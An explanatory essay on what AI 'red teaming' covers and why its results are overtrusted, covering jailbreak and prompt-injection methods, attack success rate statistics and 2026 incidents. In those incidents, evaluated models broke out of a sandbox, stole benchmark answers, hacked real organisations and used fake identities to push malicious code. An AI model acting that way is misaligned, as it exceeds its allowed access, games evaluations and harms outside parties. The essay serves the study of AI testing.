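# Red Teaming as One Name for Many AI Risk Tests, and Why Readers Overtrust the Results

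## How red teaming became the name for many kinds of AI test

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try, as an adversary would, to make a system fail. The practice is older than computers, but in artificial intelligence the phrase has also become a loose name for many other tests. AI developers use it in their system cards, the reports on tests and their results that they publish with new models. A typical card contains some version of the sentence "the model was extensively red-teamed". In September 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that it had continued a "program of rigorous testing, internal and external red-teaming, and remediation" for its model GPT-6 Astra.

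A reader told only that a model was "red teamed" cannot tell what happened. Biologists may have spent months questioning a version of the model that would answer anything, to learn how much information about pathogens it could provide. Contractors may have had forty minutes each to try to get the finished chatbot to produce an insult. A program may have sent the model thousands of machine-written prompts overnight while a second program counted the bad replies. Security engineers may have tried to copy the model off the company's servers without prompting it. Or a few employees may have reviewed bad outputs and decided which ones were serious. The developer would learn something different in each case.

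Telling these tests apart takes a few terms. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the whole product around it, including the interface, the filters, the data the model can access and the account rules. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or monitoring its users. A threat model describes who might attack or misuse the model or system being tested, with what resources and for what purpose. A state laboratory with its own copy of the model calls for a different threat model than a teenager using a chat window, and a test designed around the teenager reveals little about the risk from the laboratory.

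Red teaming is also a kind of test, in which someone tries something on a particular version of a system under particular conditions and records what happens. In an audit, an examiner checks a system or an organisation against criteria fixed beforehand. A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a published standard. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2000 security paper in which Wood and Duggan held that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about their weaknesses.

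### From war games to chatbots

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red teaming back at least to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic church established the Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The name comes from the American military, whose commanders assigned some of their own forces to play the enemy in war games and look for weak points in the defence. During the Cold War the enemy was the Soviet Union, so its side was called red, and the home side was called blue.

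Even then the term covered more than mock attacks. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort the older practice into three families of methods: building the strongest case for a view that the leadership does not hold, acting out an attack or a failure, and probing a real system for weaknesses. All three shared a habit of contrarian thinking about a whole organisation. Computer security adopted the name and much of that habit. A red team there imitates a real intruder and examines staff and procedures as well as software. Practitioners distinguish this from penetration testing, which is a narrower search for exploitable holes.

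Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and expanded its work beyond security holes to include problems such as offensive or false content. In 2022, three developers used the term "red teaming" for three quite different methods. In February, DeepMind described using one language model to write test questions for another. In April, OpenAI relied on outside experts to assess its image generator, DALL·E 2. In August, Anthropic reported paying online crowdworkers to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot.

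The public version arrived in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They tried, for example, to get a model to insist on a wrong answer to a sum or reveal a fake credit card number. Analysts at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, objected that this kind of prompting is closer to stress testing than to red teaming as security professionals know it, and that it leaves out threats such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data. Many security professionals agreed. One told Singh and colleagues that his peers respond to work on fairness or transparency with "that's not really red-teaming". A specialist in responsible AI raised a different problem: "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Red teaming is built on imitating adversaries, so it has no obvious way to account for people who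 get harmful answers to innocent questions.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The term "red teaming" entered US federal policy two months after DEF CON. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on the safe development and use of AI, relied on red teaming throughout. The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). According to the order, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment with the developers' cooperation, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often perform it. The problems they might find include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

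Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that, with these hedges, the testing need not concern security or involve an adversary. They read "red teaming" in the order as an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of test, and warned the agencies that had to apply the order not to conflate them.

Feffer and colleagues list other questions that a company trying to comply with the order would have had to guess at. These include which undesirable behaviours red teaming can catch and which it should, and who besides the developers should take part and with what resources. The order also didn't specify how a team should document and report the risks it finds, or who should manage them afterwards. Nor did it say whether red teaming is enough on its own to judge that a model is safe, or what else is needed if it is not.

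The reporting rules stretched the term further. Developers of the most powerful "dual-use" models had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write. Until that guidance existed, developers had to include the results of any red-team tests of whether a model lowers the barrier to biological weapons. Those tests measure what a model can do. A model that correctly explains how to grow a pathogen has no flaw in the ordinary sense, but it is dangerous because the explanation is correct. The same clause mentions measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", wording that suggests a scored exam.

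Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The European Union's AI Act still requires testing, and developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must disclose what adversarial testing they do.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have done the most to find out whether practice varies as much as the definition allowed. They examined six exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had published its own accounts of four of them in 2023. The details below draw on both the study and the Forum's accounts.

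| Exercise | Who did the testing | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 20 in-house specialists, later more than 50 | First GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards, then the Bing Chat product with safeguards in place |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law | Early versions, and versions with safeguards still in development |
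| DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | A version of Gopher set up for conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Biosecurity experts, for more than 150 hours | Whether the model could help someone cause biological harm, with the usual monitoring switched off |
| Anthropic, Claude 1 | Crowdworkers | Whether they could make a chatbot behave badly |
| DEF CON 2023 | Members of the public, in short sessions | Eight language models |

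Anthropic's biosecurity exercise tested the model's knowledge. Staff taught the experts how to jailbreak the model, meaning talk it out of its refusals, so that refusals would not get in the way. The results therefore show very little about how well the public product resists a determined user. Microsoft called both kinds of work red teaming. Its first round was an open-ended look at a raw model, and only the second tested a product with its protections on. Feffer and colleagues remark that some early efforts of this sort were closer to exploring capabilities than to stress testing.

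Effort varied just as widely. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and convention visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Most developers gave testers a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, hoping they would look for many kinds of harm. Some testers instead kept returning to whichever kind was easiest to produce, so the harder kinds could go untested.

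Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, but the developer released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, for only one of them. In other cases, developers withheld the details as too sensitive. No developer gave a complete account of what its exercise cost. All six exercises found problems, yet the developers released the model in every case. However, an exercise that led a company to shelve a model would be less likely to reach the news. Each of the six also exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

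The group collected 104 research papers and sorted them twice, first by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harm and how much it matters, as with hate speech or a question about bomb-making whose answer is in any library. A "consentive" risk is one that everybody recognises, such as a model leaking private data. Sixty-nine papers, about two thirds, dealt only with dissentive risks, so they measured success against a standard that reasonable people dispute. Another 19 dealt only with consentive risks, 14 with both and 2 with neither.

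The group also sorted the papers by method. In 20 papers, people wrote and judged the prompts by hand, which the group calls brute force. In 42, people had help from AI, for example to generate prompts or spot bad replies. Another 14 used a search procedure that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a language the model handles badly or a step in its training. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data. A model might resist the first kind of attacker but not the second, and both tests would count as red teaming.

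Some of the spread in this count, though not in the six exercises, comes from the choice of search terms and not from how researchers use "red teaming". Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" because they considered the techniques similar in spirit.

The comments that companies, civil society groups and individuals sent to NIST when it asked for advice on carrying out the order also show no agreed meaning for red teaming. Companies with years of practice asked the agency to define the term. Google complained that people often use it "as a catch-all" for AI safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, wanted common definitions. OpenAI, Mozilla and others asked NIST to separate the red teaming of models from the red teaming of systems. OpenAI explained that it tests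 ChatGPT again when the interface changes, even if the model stays the same.

Google and civil society groups disagreed about who should do the red teaming. Google wanted outside red teams only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that developers need not publish many of the vulnerabilities they find. Civil society groups pressed for outsiders to take part from the start. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", and they wrote a list of questions for future teams to answer.

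### The word in 2025 and 2026

All that evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, but later studies give little sign that the practice has settled. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, including people who attack models, test them or moderate harmful content. The researchers describe the boundaries between red teaming, auditing and moderation as increasingly blurred. They had to turn away two volunteers who red teamed AI in textile factories, where the risk was defective cloth.

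Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts. The practitioners' professional backgrounds shaped what they thought the task was. Some saw it as exploration, roughly a search for failures that nobody has listed yet, and others as classification, sorting a model's replies into categories of harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also reports a lack of consensus on scope, structure and assessment criteria, but its wording is so close to that of Feffer and colleagues that it hardly counts as separate evidence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how to compare attack results, limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking because of the "overly broad sense" of the term "red teaming".

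Companies also report red teaming differently. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Anthropic's 153-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page system card for GPT-5 and found a basic difference in how the two companies approach security testing.

Developers now qualify the word more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes "automated red-teaming" that the company used to check whether the model had become harder to jailbreak. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests, some of which came from "adversarial human red-teaming". The term therefore refers to a check on a defence in the first document and a source of test questions in the second. The adjectives help by identifying who or what carried out the attack, but readers also need to know what the attack was meant to find out.

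### Four activities under one name

Most of what AI developers call red teaming involves one or more of four activities. Capability discovery tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard stress test is an attempt to get past a system's safeguards to learn how much effort that takes. Automated attacks are attacks that software, often another model, generates and runs in large numbers. A severity rating is a grade, such as low or critical, that someone gives a finding or risk using a scale and their own judgement.

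These kinds of test overlap in practice. A developer can use automation to explore a model's abilities or to attack its filters, and one team may do several kinds of test in a single engagement. For GPT-4o, a model that accepts and produces speech, OpenAI asked its red teamers to carry out "exploratory capability discovery", assess new risks and stress test safeguards that its engineers were still changing.

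## Finding what a model can do, and testing whether its safeguards hold

OpenAI asked its GPT-4o testers to find out what the model could do and whether its safeguards held. These jobs require opposite conditions. Testers need the safeguards off when they measure what a model can do, because a refusal ends the test before the model has attempted the task. To test whether the safeguards hold, they need them on, in the same form that users will get.

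In capability discovery, the tester sets a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and gives the model any tools and hints likely to help it do its best. In a safeguard stress test, the tester tries to get something the system is supposed to withhold.

| | Capability discovery | Safeguard stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do when nothing holds it back? | How much effort does it take to get a forbidden result out of this system? |
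| Version tested | The model with filters off, sometimes a "helpful-only" version that lacks safety training | The product, or a close copy, with its safeguards on |
| Usual testers | Subject specialists, or evaluators with special access from the developer | People skilled at getting round rules, and attack software |
| What counts as a finding | The model completes a dangerous task, and someone competent confirms that the result works | The system gives out something that its safeguards should have blocked |
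| Meaning of a null result | These testers, with these tools, did not bring the ability out | The safeguards withstood this much effort from these attackers |

After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET reported that the distinction between red teaming and "capability elicitation", another name for capability discovery, is "particularly unclear". People often use the two terms interchangeably. A current example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results from a company that runs attack competitions. The site's main heading is "Gray Swan tests AI models for harmful capabilities", but its benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks. A model that contains detailed knowledge of nerve agents could still get a perfect score on both if its safeguards blocked every jailbreak.

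### Why a capability result is a lower bound

A lower bound is a figure that the true value may exceed but cannot fall below. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can do at least that much, even if it fails on a later attempt. A model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because the prompt may have been clumsy, or the model may have lacked a tool or run out of time. Further training may also add the missing skill.

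METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, ran into this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before, and METR could not set the limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects of several weeks. The tasks alone could not support that judgement, and METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

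Testers try to raise the lower bound by giving models favorable conditions. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access, since a capable human attacker would also have the internet. To "estimate maximal cyber capabilities", OpenAI (2026) runs a hacking benchmark without the filters it uses in its products. But "maximal" overstates the result, which is only the most capability the testers managed to bring out.

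The lower bound also holds only if the model did the task itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking that benchmark had stolen test solutions from the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A score that included the stolen answers would overstate the models' skill at the benchmark's problems, although the theft showed considerable skill of a different kind.

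### Why a safeguard result holds only for the effort spent

The result of a stress test is hard to interpret unless the testers also say how many people attacked, for how long, how often they could try and what they knew about the defences. If nobody gets through in a month with prize money on offer, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards hold than if nobody gets through in an afternoon.

Competitions are one way to put a lot of effort into finding new attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes them as a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure. In one contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, an average of about 21,000 per model. They used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding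 instructions in material that the model will read. At least one attack succeeded against every model. A test with only a few dozen attacks might well have found none that worked on some of them.

Gray Swan's tracker specifies the effort behind its figures, which give the chance of a break "within one attempt". In November 2026 the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have roughly even odds of at least one break after 50 attempts on the first model or 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time, which makes persistence less useful, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal.

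A result may also fail to carry over to another way of using the same model. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan and teaches at Carnegie Mellon, discussed an example in CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. According to the programme's summary, a benchmark called Agent Harm revealed models that refuse harmful requests in text but comply once they have tools, which a stress test of the chat window alone would have missed.

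### Four combinations of results

*Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, uses the example of the nerve gas sarin to separate the question of what a model can do from the question of whether its safeguards hold. If a model refuses to explain how to make sarin, the safeguard has worked. But the refusal would look the same whether the model could have given a correct method or only confident nonsense, so it provides no evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry. To test that knowledge, testers have to get past the refusal or use a version of the model without the safeguard, and then have a chemist check the answer.

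A developer may test a model for a dangerous ability and also test the safeguards meant to block its use. If testers find the ability but can't get past the safeguards, the case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards. That case applies only to attackers who are no more capable or persistent than the testers. It doesn't cover a thief who copies the model and runs it without filters, or a trusted partner who has a version with the filters off.

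If testers find the ability and also get past the safeguards, they have shown that a user could obtain dangerous help from the system. This is the firmest of the four results because testers have observed both the ability and the bypass. They still need to check that the answer they extracted is as good as the unguarded model's, since the method that gets past a filter may also garble the reply. The seriousness of the finding depends on further judgements, including how hard the bypass was.

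Sometimes testers get past a model's safeguards but find nothing dangerous. For example, the model may give instructions for making sarin that are wrong. The safeguard is faulty, but as far as anyone knows, there is little immediate danger. The fault matters more if the next model has the same safeguard and is better at chemistry.

Finding no dangerous ability and no way past the safeguards is the most reassuring combination of results, but it supports the weakest conclusions because both are null results. If the testers used the guarded product throughout, the two results may not even be separate, because the refusals that show the safeguards holding could also have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic avoided this problem in its Claude 2 biosecurity exercise by teaching the experts to jailbreak the model.

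### Testing the guarded and unguarded versions together

To address this overlap, CSET suggests that exercises meant to test a model's guardrails should perhaps always include a version of the model without them, so that testers can compare the two.

Suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests to a model with safeguards and get usable help on four. They send the same requests to a version without safeguards and get usable help on 80, so the safeguards stopped 76 of the 80 answers. A second model also gives usable help on four requests with safeguards, but on only five without them, so its safeguards stopped only one answer. Its score is low almost entirely because the model lacks the ability to help, and the score could rise quickly if the model became more capable.

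CSET also suggests comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by their edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Developers could track this number as they strengthen the model. But it doesn't measure how difficult a successful prompt is to find, since an attacker might need a month to discover that changing one word is enough.

Comparing a model's scores with and without safeguards is hard to arrange. Outside testers need the developer's permission to use an unguarded version, and versions can be unguarded to different degrees. A developer can switch off a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. Safety training is part of the model itself, so removing its effect means using a different version, which may differ in more than its refusals. The comparison also has the limits of both tests, since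 the unguarded score is still a lower bound on what the model can do and the guarded score still depends on the attackers' effort.

### What zero failures can rule out

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. For one kind of null result, statistics can be used to calculate how much weakness could still exist.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester sees no failures and wants to know how large *p* could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the value of *p* at which

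(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The limit is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 10,000, it is about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true number could be zero, but a test of this size cannot rule out 300. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

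Even these figures hold only under good conditions. If the 10,000 trials are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more information than 100 trials, and the bound could be closer to 3% than to 0.03%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The trials also have to resemble the use the developer wants to know about, because results from polite questions in English are weak evidence of how the model handles rude ones in Zulu.

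The bound does not hold at all against an attacker who adapts, because it is calculated as if failures turn up at random, and an attacker searches for them. An odd string of text might never appear in a million ordinary conversations and still work every time for someone who knows it. The attacker can even search on a different system from the one under test. CyberScoop's summary of the Fredrikson interview mentions jailbreaks that people found on small models with openly available files and that "transferred straight to frontier systems".

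The formula also can't use a failed capability test to set an upper limit on a model's ability. If a model fails a task 10,000 times with a poor prompt, the tester learns only that the model rarely, if ever, succeeds with that prompt. The model might succeed on the first try with a better one.

### How instructions change what red-teamers find

The instructions that red-teamers receive also limit what they are likely to find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (November 2026) measured this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using AI agents as the red-teamers. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by software. The instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some were little more than a direction to make the AI behave badly, while others were more than 500 words long.

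The researchers used real instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI had written for human testers. A language model wrote nine versions of each, one for every combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of precision, giving 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific asked for steps to make the poison ricin.

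The same AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. The researchers used them on five models with openly available files, for 22,500 attacks in all. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies on a ten-point scale, with six or more counting as a successful attack. Some models failed to respond properly, which left 20,812 usable results.

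| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The results differed by type of harm. The partial recovery in the average at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, the success rate fell with each increase in specificity. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those for ricin succeeded only 5.3% of the time. Feffer and colleagues attribute the gap to strong refusals of the explicit request. A developer that tested only for ricin would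 have judged the model's defences stronger than one that tested for physical harm in general.

How much this matters is less clear than the differences suggest. The researchers estimated that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model, which makes the choice of topic nearly as important as the choice of model. But the four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The evidence on examples and definitions is the weakest, because those features came with the five original templates and the researchers did not vary them separately, so the instructions with examples may have worked better for some other reason.

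The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. No human red-teamers took part, so it is unknown whether people would respond to the instructions in the same way.

Even when an exercise finds no harm, it "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", in the paper's words. Extra trials don't solve this, because they shrink the 3/*n* bound only for the sort of prompt that the exercise's instructions tend to produce.

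### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models taking hacking tests reached real computer systems outside the tests, and three organisations disclosed incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. That led Anthropic to search its own records, and it published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August.

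All of these were capability tests. The models had to find hidden information by breaking into machines, and the testers had reduced the safeguards to see how well the models could do it. The tests differed in the state of the safeguards and in the models' access to the internet.

| Disclosure | Safeguards during the test | Internet access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Refusals of hacking requests reduced, product classifiers off | No direct access; the models broke out | Models got into Hugging Face's systems |
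| Anthropic, 30 July | Classifiers and misuse monitoring off, safety training left in | Open by mistake, at an outside testing partner | Models got into the systems of three organisations |
| AISI, 4 August | Developers' hacking classifiers off | Open on purpose | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI identified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

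The developers were open about the missing safeguards. In a statement on the AISI tests, OpenAI (2026) wrote that testing with lowered safeguards is meant to measure underlying capability, not "how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the models in its own incidents and in AISI's as "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes".

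Press accounts were less precise. Nolan (2026) began *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* by reporting that Anthropic had said its models "broke out of" a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic had written that the models reached the internet by an open path and never deliberately tried to escape, and Nolan later explained the mistake that left the path open. Another story in Fortune (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models".

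Stokel-Walker covered the AISI incident in Scientific American, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The article is accurate and explains that AISI had disabled the filters to test the models' maximum capabilities and that no agent broke out. But the phrase "safety tests" in the title could lead a reader to think that the safeguards were on and had failed. The phrase is defensible because AISI runs such tests for safety reasons, but here it was testing the models' capabilities.

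Fredrikson drew this distinction in the CyberScoop interview. The summary says that the "sandbox escapes" happened in "cybersecurity capability evals with the guardrails off", not in safety testing. That is right about the kind of test, but it doesn't describe all the incidents accurately. Only the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case broke out of a sealed environment, and some guardrails were still on. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, and OpenAI describes refusals in the Hugging Face case as "reduced".

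The Hugging Face case is strong evidence of capability, because the models found and used previously unknown security holes. Anthropic's three cases add little, since the models relied on basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. None of the runs provides direct evidence about the safeguards in released products, because those safeguards were off. Anthropic wrote in July that they would have blocked the behaviour, which may be true, but the runs cannot confirm it.

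The incidents mainly showed how the models behave when a task gives them reason to exceed its limits, which the tests were not designed to measure. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" may obscure the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, took the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised.

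Anthropic moved towards Hobbhahn's view. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By the end of August it blamed both. It named two alignment problems: reasoning that explained away signs that the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The incidents also show that a failure rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's test, or about one in five. The tasks, the models and the definition of an incident all differed,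 so neither rate can be used to estimate the other, or the rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic's July count was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is another null result, and it depends on how well the scan detects incidents. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, a scan that misses about half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

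Testers have since restricted their tests. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep internet access off by default, state in every prompt what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. These measures make the tests safer but remove some of the freedom a real attacker would have, so a model that fails under the new conditions might have succeeded under the old ones.

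## Automated attacks and what a success rate measures

Because automated attacks run in large numbers, testers can report both how a model fails and how often. The usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge marks as achieved under a stated counting rule. Developers use ASRs to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers use them to show that a new attack is stronger than older ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that these rates often can't support either claim.

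### How an automated test runs

An automated jailbreaking test starts with a set of harmful requests, such as one for help building a phishing website. An attack program changes each request in ways that might get past the model's refusals. It may add a string of odd characters, put the words into code, or have another language model reword the request after each refusal. The target model then answers under particular settings, such as its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. A judge, usually another model, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. Finally, a counting rule turns the marks into one number.

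Readers can easily overlook what an attack success rate counts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define it as the share of all inputs that produce a jailbroken response. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreaking papers usually count goals, where each original request is one goal no matter how many versions of it the program tries. If a program tries 100 versions of each of ten requests, and one version of each request works, the success rate is 1% of attempts or 100% of goals.

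Even with the rule fixed, the ASR can change between runs because models don't always give the same answer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several runs. They also warn against comparing the ASRs of different applications, because a fair test uses requests suited to the application, such as banking requests for a bank's chatbot.

### Searches and benchmarks

In some automated tests, a program searches for new failures, using the target's replies to choose its next attempt. It is more likely to find something if it is allowed more attempts. Other tests use a fixed benchmark, a list of requests or finished attacks that testers run on every model. A benchmark is easy to repeat and helps testers compare models, but it can't reveal an attack that nobody has put on the list. If its contents get into a model's training data, the model's score may improve without the model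 becoming safer against other attacks.

Both get called red teaming, partly because they use the same tools and produce the same kind of number, and partly because benchmarks often contain attacks that human red-teamers wrote. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section headed "External Red Teaming" that reports results on a fixed benchmark. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition in which people attacked leading models in 28 scenarios. These attacks were chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. People did the red teaming during the competition, and the test of Opus 5 replayed their attacks.

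In the same document, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It had already dropped an older benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

Some red teaming seeks only an example of a failure, which Chouldechova and colleagues describe as a kind of "existence proof". They exempt this work from their criticism, which applies when someone turns the results into a percentage and compares it with another.

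### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rate among patients in general. Statisticians call the quantity doctors want to know the estimand, and the figure from the trial is an estimate of it. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the trial would not show which treatment was better, no matter how many patients took part.

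An ASR is also an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. To define that probability, testers must specify what counts as success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The paper calls this specification a probabilistic threat model.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared meaningfully if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure. Comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't fix a failure of either kind.

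A precise definition of a harmful answer is also not enough. Testers could define one as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety.

### One try against the best of 392

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's settings instead of the wording of the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

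Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures came from different counting rules. For GCG, the researchers refined the added string over 500 steps and then took one answer from the model. For their own attack, they took eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded.

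If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each try at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. An attack that rarely works can therefore look almost perfect when one success is enough. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two numbers. A fairer comparison would have given GCG credit if any of 392 of its 500 strings had worked.

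The Microsoft team then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting. On the same Llama model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature.

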